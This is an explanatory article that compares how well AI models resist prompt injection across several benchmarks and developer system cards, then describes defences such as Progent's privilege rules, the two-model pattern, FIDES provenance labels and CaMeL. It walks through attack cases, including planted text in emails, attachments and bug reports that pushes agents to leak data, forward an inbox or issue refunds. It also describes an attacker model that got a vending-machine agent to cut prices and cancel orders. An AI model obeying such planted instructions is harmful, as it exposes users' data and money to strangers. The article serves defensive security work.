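All the models in the competition now have successors. PromptArmor's more recent *FrontierBreach* (November 2026) tested 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results.

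| Model | Weights | Attack success | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Check with Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Check with xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

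The leaderboard shows each developer's country but not whether its models' weights are public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide their models in the table as hosted services. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists close relatives of two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, as having closed weights. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro as open-weight models. A developer may handle a new release differently from earlier ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, but a buyer should still confirm K3's status on Moonshot's release page, and Grok 4.5's with xAI.

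The newest models from the three best-known American developers have a clear lead. After allowing for the margins of error, Claude Fable 5.2 is well below both of the models in the table that AISI counts as open. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that OpenAI released a few months earlier, is statistically level with GLM-5.2, so an organisation that insisted on a closed model in the summer of 2026 might have gained no extra resistance to injection.

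These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Arena's. PromptArmor reports the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded and labels the results "k=5", which normally means five runs per case. The Arena counted every attempt, including the clumsy ones participants made while learning, and required concealment in most scenarios. PromptArmor also designs its cases to succeed against the newest models, and advertises that they do so more often than those in other benchmarks. The ranking is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

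Smaller tests don't always produce the same ranking. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6% each for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi and GLM, whose developers have published weights for other models in the same series, did better than two of the closed models. With 50 cases, however, the difference between 6% and 2% is only two successful attacks.

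The same benchmark has a group chat test with 15 cases, and all five models failed every one, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. Either test alone would have misled a buyer about how much the choice of model matters, because Opus 4.6 looked nearly safe on email but did no better than the other models in group chat.

Success rates for attacks also varied widely in Gray Swan's latest public contest, held in November 2026. They succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24 ranked models to break, and on 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Gray Swan uses these contests to collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the rates are weaker evidence about injection alone.

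### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in May 2026 and found that no two developers measured the same thing.

| Developer | What it published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Success rates for adaptive attacks on browser agents | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
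| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Robustness to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other apps | 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | A statement that resistance had improved | No figure |
| Meta, Llama | Success rates on AgentDojo with and without added guardrails | 17.6% without, 1.75% with |

Anthropic's 31.5% is the largest figure in the table, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had the worst model, because its test was much harder than OpenAI's. Professional attackers had ten tries at each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, and they adapted their attacks to the model's responses. OpenAI replayed attacks it already knew. Anthropic also tested tool use, coding and general computer use, and disclosed that the coding results were worse than the previous model's.

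In the browser tests, about 400 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without the surrounding safeguards, and about six (0.5%) succeeded with them. None succeeded with the safeguards on and reasoning off. In coding, the safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. VentureBeat notes that the low browser rate applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Cowork. Developers who call Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API get the model without those safeguards, so the 0.5% rate doesn't apply to a support assistant built that way.

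Newer Claude models have improved further. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic lists injection resistance in coding, computer use and browsing as the largest gains in agent safety. Anthropicqualifies Mythos 5.1, in that model's September 2026 card, as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

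Yet Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 10.0% on FrontierBreach. Its rates on the three tests are therefore 0%, 2% and 10%, and all three may be accurate. Anthropic's safeguards help explain the 0%, and PromptArmor's longer tasks and unfamiliar attacks may explain the 10%.

Product names can also mislead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which are meant to stop harmful requests from users. They don't imply that Fable would be better than Mythos at ignoring instructions in a customer's email.

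*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures for OpenAI's newer models from the company's October 2026 system card, partly through another blog's analysis. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, while the related GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect ones. Sol therefore failed to resist about 0.01% of direct injections and 2.9% of indirect ones. The second rate, nearly 300 times the first, is the relevant one for an application that reads email.

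### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI attributes much of its recent progress to an attacker model it trained. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes this model, which is used only to find attacks that work on other models. Like a human tester, it sends an attack, observes the response and tries again.

GPT-Red learned to attack through self-play against several defending models that trained at the same time. Each exercise specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a web page or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

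Training the attacker, GPT-Red, used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Once trained, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and kept the attacker private.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on its own copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The gap is a reason for caution about the Arena's rankings, because a model on which human participants rarely succeeded may have looked robust because they didn't find its weaknesses in the time available.

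GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tried attacks in a simulation, then used the best ones on the real machine. They got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker could misuse the support assistant's refund tool in a similar way.

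According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scores above 97% on several benchmarks for indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, which matters because a model could lower the attack success rate just by doing less.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on FrontierBreach

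GPT-5.6 Sol fails on one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections, yet it failed in a third of PromptArmor's cases. Nobody has run an experiment to find out why, but the two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

One difference is the route of the attack. The 0.05% failure rate is for direct injections, whereas PromptArmor puts its attacks in the files and other material that an agent reads while working. For indirect attacks, OpenAI reports more than 97% resisted, which means a failure rate of under 3%. The change of route could therefore raise the expected rate up to sixtyfold, but this still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

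The source of the attacks probably explains more. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in environments that GPT-Red had not trained on, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train the model. The result is good evidence that the model learned to resist GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would resist people who attack in other ways, especially if models mostly memorise known attacks, as Ye and colleagues think.

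Even within OpenAI's results, an average can hide attacks that succeed much more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that this type works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be far above 0.05%.

PromptArmor's tasks are also long and detailed, which gives an attacker more ways to make a harmful step look like part of the job. In a bond portfolio analysis, a document may legitimately tell the analyst to download a file, so the model has to judge whether the step serves the user. A malicious instruction of this kind is closer to the false travel approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe than to an obvious order to ignore earlier instructions. If GPT-Red's training scenarios contained few such tasks, the model would have learned little about them.

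Finally, OpenAI averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, many of which may be poor, while PromptArmor selects attacks that it expects to work. Running GPT-Red on PromptArmor's tasks, and PromptArmor's attacks in OpenAI's environments, would show how much each difference affects the results. Until someone does this, the FrontierBreach result is safer to plan around for an agent that does long office tasks, because the attacks behind it come from outside the company that trained the model.

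### How much the weights explain

Publishing a model's weights does not change how the model responds to an email. Open weights help an attacker prepare, as white-box attacks demonstrate, but the Arena's participants attacked both open and closed models by sending text. The gap in resistance they found must therefore come from other ways that open and closed models tend to differ.

Training effort is the most likely of these explanations. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability, and models from the same developer can differ widely. On FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7. The rates were 38.6% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 15.2% for its Muse Wonder. Newer models are not always more resistant, as Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 50.0%, did worse than Kimi K3.

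The companies with the lowest attack success rates have advantages that a smaller developer would struggle to match. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on a major training run. Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, but the public got 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model, so other developers have less to train on. However, published methods such as *SecPO* let anyone retrain an open-weight model to resist injection, so the gap could close.

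The evidence that larger models resist injection better is mixed. In the Arena, attack success fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, the largest of the three. On FrontierBreach, DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash scored 49.5% and V4-Pro 51.4%, a difference well within the margins of error. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did better than the older Inkling, at 30.0% against 39.0%. An operator who runs a small or compressed model shouldn't infer its attack success rate from that of the larger version.

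Reasoning has no consistent effect either. It lowered the attack success rate on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30% in the transfer test, but the few successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards occurred only when reasoning was on. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, so a team that uses a lower setting would need to run its own tests.

Safeguards have the largest measured effect. In Anthropic's browser test, they reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 60, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attack success rate on FrontierBreach is about 21 times Gemini 4 Carbon's. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but a weak model with good safeguards could plausibly be safer than a strong model without them. Operators can add safeguards to open-weight models too. Meta's guardrails cut attack success by a factor of ten, though only against AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

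Cisco has published one report on open-weight models and another on closed ones, but both mostly test a hostile user who keeps pressing the model to break its rules. They are therefore more useful for choosing a public chatbot than an agent that reads strangers' documents. In the open-weight report, Chang and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, two to ten times as often as single messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that closed models also ranked differently depending on whether the attacker had one turn or several.

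### What this means for choosing a model

On current evidence, the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best starting point for an application that reads text from strangers. Their lead over GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on FrontierBreach is too large to be chance, and the earlier Arena results also favour Claude and GPT. But this evidence favours particular models, and gives no reason to choose a closed model with poor results over an open one with better results.

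A buyer should ask for the attack success rate on the kind of work the application will do. VentureBeat recommends treating a use as untested if the vendor has published nothing about it, and getting written confirmation of whether a rate applies to the API or only to the vendor's own product. For the support assistant, a result for email with tool calls would be much more useful than one for browsing. General rankings won't provide this information, since most agent benchmarks measure usefulness but not security, as Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* observes.

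The shop may still have good reasons to run an open-weight model, such as keeping customer emails off a provider's servers. How much resistance it can safely give up depends on what a successful attack would achieve. If code limits order lookups to the sender's own account and caps refunds, an attacker who gets past GLM-5.2 gains little more than one who gets past Claude. If the assistant can look up any customer's order, even Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is too high, because the attacker can send another email.

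## Enforcing rules on tool calls outside the model

An attacker who can always send another email may eventually find one that works, so the shop needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's resistance. Policy checks provide this by having ordinary code decide whether each refund or email the model proposes goes ahead. People who write this code should assume that an attacker has already fooled the model.

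### Principles from older security work

Narisetty and colleagues trace these checks to ideas security researchers developed in the 1970s. One is complete mediation, which means every action must pass the check. A check on the email tool achieves little if the agent can also run a script that sends email. The check must also be protected from tampering and simple enough for people to verify. A second language model is a poor choice for the check because an attacker may be able to fool it too.

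Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because an agent's task changes with every request. An agent needs permission to send email when a user asks it to write to Alice, but that permission is dangerous when the user asks for a summary of unread mail, because one of the messages may contain instructions to send something.

Integrity levels rank data by how far the system can trust it. Under rules that Biba published in 1977, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and can no longer change anything at a higher one. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could not issue a refund until someone with authority approved it.

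### Rules about each call

The simplest designs check a tool call's name and arguments. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take effect first, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent can try something else.

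In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. A language model proposes new rules that also allow the agent to read email and post to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow so that it can post only to that name.
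4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so the code blocks the call.
5. The agent receives an error message, carries on and posts the summary.

The second step is risky because a model is rewriting the rules after reading text that an attacker could have influenced. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, the system automatically accepts new rules *P′* only when

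A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

A change to the rules needs approval if it would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses such changes automatically. Only 6% of the changes in the researchers' tests needed approval. An organisation can also write permanent rules, such as a ban on refunds above the purchase price, which take priority over the rules for a particular task.

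Progent checks an argument's value but doesn't track where the value came from. A rule that lets an agent email anyone in the company allows the email whether the recipient came from the user or from a planted note.

### Two models and a controller

A different approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model has tools and reads only trusted input. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is:

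1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores it in a variable, $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary in $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so a planted instruction in either can't reach it. The controller may pass on an answer from the quarantined model only if code can check that the answer is harmless, for example by confirming that it is one of a fixed list of categories.

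Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to trick the user into, for instance, copying private data into a website.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes another gap in the pattern. Separating the models protects the choice of tool but may leave the data passed to it open to manipulation. In an example Willison later used, the user's request is "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The privileged model can correctly decide to send an email without knowing the document or Bob's address. But if the quarantined model extracts the address from meeting notes, text planted in the notes can supply a different one.

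### Labels that record where data came from

Provenance labels close this gap. Each label is attached to a piece of data and records where the data came from and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built around these labels at Microsoft.

Each label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality can be a list of permitted readers. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both may read the result:

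{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything in the prompt. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies rules such as these:

- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

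The second rule alone doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can steal. The first rule can also be looser. For example, the system might require a message to have a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

With this alone, an agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it read one email. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted data into variables, as in the two-model pattern, while the main model still sees the trusted parts of a tool's result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies the two-model pattern as the basis of both FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL.

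For some tasks, the main model needs information from the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. FIDES can query the quarantined model for such an email and accept only "yes" or "no". The label records this restriction, and the shop's rules may let the agent act on a yes or no where they would reject free text. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details into a form for the calendar tool. An attacker could still add a false meeting to the calendar, but couldn't turn the task into a bank transfer.

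### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL goes further by settling the whole plan in advance:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model.
3. Every value carries a label with its sources and permitted readers.
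4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. It returns "allow" or "deny".

For Bob's document, the program would find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Planted text could still change the address, but the policy can deny the call if the person at that address isn't allowed to read the document.

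*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) specifies that the guarantee about the plan allows untrusted data to affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but not to add a new one. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on the program. If one branch deletes a file and the other keeps it, an attacker may be able to choose between them. CaMeL's plan has to allow for every possibility at the start, while FIDES consults its main model after each step and can adapt to what it finds.

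### Which design suits which task

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* sets out six patterns that all aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a harmful action once an agent has taken it in. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | A suitable task | What planted text can still do |
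|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Sending customers to the right order or settings page | Choose another action on the list, if it is in the user's message |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Emailing today's calendar to a manager | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Finding this month's invoices among many files | Get its own document misclassified |
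| Two models | A model without tools reads untrusted text for one that has them | Drafting a reply from information in several emails | Change the draft |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | A task with several steps that the model can predict | Change data within the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Quoting a price to a customer who may try to talk the model into a discount | Influence the database search that comes first |

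A fixed plan doesn't help much if its tools are too powerful. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant plans to use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make the assistant move sensitive files to a public drive, so the plan needs to fix the important arguments as well as the tools.

The recruitment system that scores CVs suits map-reduce, with a separate model reading each CV and returning a number. Hidden text in one CV then can't lower the scores of other candidates. It can still raise its own candidate's score, which was the attacker's aim, so the recruiter would need another check on high scores.

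### One hostile email under both kinds of rule

Most of these designs assume the user's request is trusted, but for the support assistant, a stranger's email is both the request and the untrusted content. The shop therefore has to supply a trusted request itself. For example, it could write a standing instruction to answer each message using the account it came from, and have code choose that account.

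Suppose a customer reports a broken parcel and forwards an attachment that somebody else wrote. Hidden text in the attachment tells the assistant to look up another customer's order and email it to an outside address, and the model follows it. With privilege rules like Progent's, the shop could have written:

```
allow  look_up_order  when order in [5120, 5388]
allow  send_email     when to == customer_address
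allow  refund         when order in [5120, 5388] and amount <= 30
```

Code fills in the two order numbers and the address from the customer's account before the model reads the email. When the model then requests an order that isn't on the list and tries to write to the outside address, the code blocks both calls. The assistant can still reply about the parcel.

The rules also block some legitimate requests. If a customer asks the shop to send an invoice to their accountant, an employee has to send it because the accountant's address isn't the one on the account.

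Under provenance labels, the email and attachment are untrusted, and only the sender and the shop's staff may read them. Looking up an order changes nothing, so the rules allow it, including for the other customer's order. But only that customer and the staff may read the record. After the lookup, the text in the model's context may therefore go only to staff:

{sender, staff} ∩ {other customer, staff} = {staff}

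The code blocks the email to the outside address because its owner isn't on the list. It also blocks any further reply to the sender in the same session, so the attack still prevents an honest customer from getting an automatic answer.

| Call | Privilege rules | Provenance labels |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up another customer's order | Blocked | Allowed, but then only staff may receive the results |
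| Email that order to an outside address | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reply to the sender about their own order | Allowed | Allowed, unless the session has read someone else's data |
| Send the sender's invoice to their accountant | Blocked | Blocked |
| Issue a refund because hidden text demands it | Allowed up to £30 | Blocked |
| Issue a refund that an honest customer requests | Allowed up to £30 | Blocked |

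The last two rows show the main trade-off. The call is the same in both, and privilege rules allow it each time, while labels block it each time because an untrusted email led to the request.

The shop has to make some exceptions to the label rules. If every outgoing email required trusted input, the assistant could never answer anyone, so the rule for replies should check only whether the recipient may read the data. For refunds, the shop could follow FIDES and ask a quarantined model to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the customer reports damage. The worst result would be a false "yes", and fixed rules on the amount and payment method would limit the loss.

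### Results and what they cost

Most published results come from the AgentDojo benchmark. The table gives the main figures. Attack success is a share of test cases, except for FIDES, where it is a count. The tests used different models and set-ups, so the figures can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design and model | Attack success, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with | Reported overhead |
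|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack | About 15 times as many model calls |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 successes → 0 | About 84% → 50% | – |
| CaMeL, o3 | No successes within its threat model | 84% → 77% | 2.82 times the input tokens |

The CaMeL figures come from Narisetty and colleagues, who also report that it uses 2.73 times as many output tokens. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee about which actions can happen, but the extra tokens will noticeably raise the bill for an operator who pays by the token.

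Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent that had the same policy checks but handled them badly. However, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no checks, about 50% against 84% when the four simulated environments are weighted equally.

Part of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against acting on untrusted text should prevent. Another part came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused the variables or read data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Today's models would probably lose less, but this would need testing.

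Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is for a setting that automatically approves every change to the rules, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. When the rules were written at the start and never changed, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every later expansion of them, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successes used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that push an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop that.

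Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight tasks from each of three environments and ran everything three times. With Progent, attack success fell from 58.3% to 10.8% on Slack tasks and from 19.0% to 1.9% on banking tasks. In the third environment, office work, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so Progent's effect on attacks could not be measured there.

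The researchers also wrote one adaptive attack, which presented the harmful action as a routine step so that the model writing the rules would permit it. Its average success rate was 2.6%, lower than the fixed attack's, which makes it a weak test. They suspect that the milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The result is still encouraging because the attack targeted the one part of Progent that depends on a model's judgement.

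Usefulness held up much less well than in the original tests. On Slack tasks under attack, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The small model probably wrote poorer rules than GPT-4o, so an operator who uses a cheaper model to write the rules may find that more work is blocked.

### Wrong labels and wrong rules

A policy check can fail if the labels it relies on are wrong. If a user pastes in text that an attacker wrote, the system labels it as the user's own. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft describes this as a current limitation and is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should be untrusted by default. The shop would be safer with that stricter default, because a forgotten label would then block a legitimate action, and somebody would notice.

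For applications with many tools, *APPA* (2026) instead lets developers add labels gradually. It is designed so that a call allowed while some labels are missing would still be allowed once they were added.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, that writing rules by hand is error-prone, and that a hostile tool result may lead the model to relax them. Progent's solver partly addresses the last objection by detecting every change that expands what the rules allow. But it can't determine whether such a change is wise, and a user may approve a bad one.

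Shi and colleagues tested this with three adaptive attacks while automatically approving every change, and attack success rose only marginally. This result shows that the rule-writing model was fairly hard to mislead in these tests, but it is not a proof like the solver's.

Policies for individual tools have the same weakness. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed policies can express limits that simple labels can't, but they make security depend on someone writing each policy correctly. A uniform rule about who may read what leaves fewer places to make a mistake.

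### Leaks and harms that the checks miss

An agent can reveal private data without sending it. Suppose it visits one page of a website if a customer has an unpaid bill and a different page if not. Whoever runs the site learns whether the customer has an unpaid bill, although neither request contains any customer data. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would be impractical, because after reading anything private the agent could no longer do anything an outsider might see. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a data-tracking system for Android phones, involve the same compromise.

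CaMeL has similar leaks. Narisetty and colleagues report that its designers demonstrated two, including one in which an attacker triggers an error that reveals information by occurring. *APPA*'s guarantees do not cover timing leaks. For most businesses, these leaks are a small risk compared with an agent that can email whole records. They matter more when a single fact is valuable, such as whether two companies are discussing a merger.

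An injection can also do harm without causing a forbidden tool call. A planted document might lead the support assistant to give a customer the wrong returns policy, and the reply would pass every check on recipients and readers. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope and recommend combining it with defences inside the model. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require all of a message's content to be trusted, but an agent under that policy couldn't send anyone a summary of an email.

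Tasks that ask an agent to act on what a stranger wrote are the hardest to secure. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but users tire of this. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES reduce the attacker's influence, but an attacker who controls a single answer can still decide the outcome of some actions, such as approving a loan.

### How well the checks withstand a determined attacker

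Narisetty and colleagues see too little adaptive testing as the main gap in this research. The policy-check designs have been tested mostly against fixed attacks, as were the twelve earlier defences that looked nearly perfect until attackers adapted to them. The test by Narisetty and colleagues is a start, but it covers only one defence and one hand-written attack, with no white-box search.

Policy checks should hold up better than detectors. An attacker can defeat a detector by finding text that it misclassifies, but rewording an attack doesn't change which calls a correct rule permits. If a rule correctly blocks emails to outsiders, the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls. The most informative test would therefore use attacks confined to those calls, which Narisetty and colleagues name as their next study.

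*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that such attacks can work. It adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The plan is fixed, but a model still has to interpret each screenshot. An attacker could mislead that model with a fake cookie banner or small changes to the image's pixels, without changing the plan. The pixel attack succeeded even when the researchers added a second model to check the first and accepted many false alarms.

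The paper also measured how many extra tokens two planning styles used. Its version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's total, or 6.57 times with the second checking model. A FIDES version added 29.6 times the undefended agent's total because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step. An agent that works through screenshots therefore gets less protection from a fixed plan than one that calls well-defined tools, and may use more tokens to get it.

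### Products and new designs in 2026

Businesses can now buy or install some of these checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with rules written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. Administrators can describe a rule in plain English, and the service converts it to Cedar. Somebody should read the converted rule, because the gateway will enforce it even if it is wrong.

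According to AWS, the gateway blocks every call that the rules don't allow when a policy is attached. But it covers only the calls that go through it, so complete mediation fails if the support assistant also has a direct connection to the payment system. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

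In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent sorts public bug reports and can read a project's files. An attacker plants an instruction in a report to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the post and asks a person whether to allow it, naming the tool and the label that caused the block.

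Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that the company developed with GitHub for GitHub's MCP server, and experimental support for them in Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The labels mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Treating private content as trusted is generous, because people inside a company can paste in a stranger's text, as the Jira tracker example showed.

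Labels can also catch honest mistakes. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent the reply.

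*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep agents flexible. It gives each tool call to a separate worker agent, which reads the untrusted result and returns only values that fit a fixed format, so the rest of the text never enters the main agent's context. Planted text that arrives early has more chances to influence an undefended agent. In the paper's tests without defences, on tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first result and 5.9% when it arrived in the third.

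Separation alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 63.5% without a defence, perhaps because its context contained less irrelevant text. A free-text field would weaken the separation, as it would in the shop's refund form.

Other designs extend earlier ones to new settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL's guarantees to groups of agents, where the policy must cover tool calls across the whole group. *SPA* addresses agents that keep information between requests. For these agents, a label is useless if the software discards it when saving a note to memory.

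### Why the weights make little difference here

A policy check examines a tool call, which looks the same whether it came from an open-weight model or a closed one. AWS similarly says its gateway enforces the rules however a developer has built the agent. An attacker with the weights can search for text that makes the model request a forbidden refund every time, but the policy check will still refuse each request.

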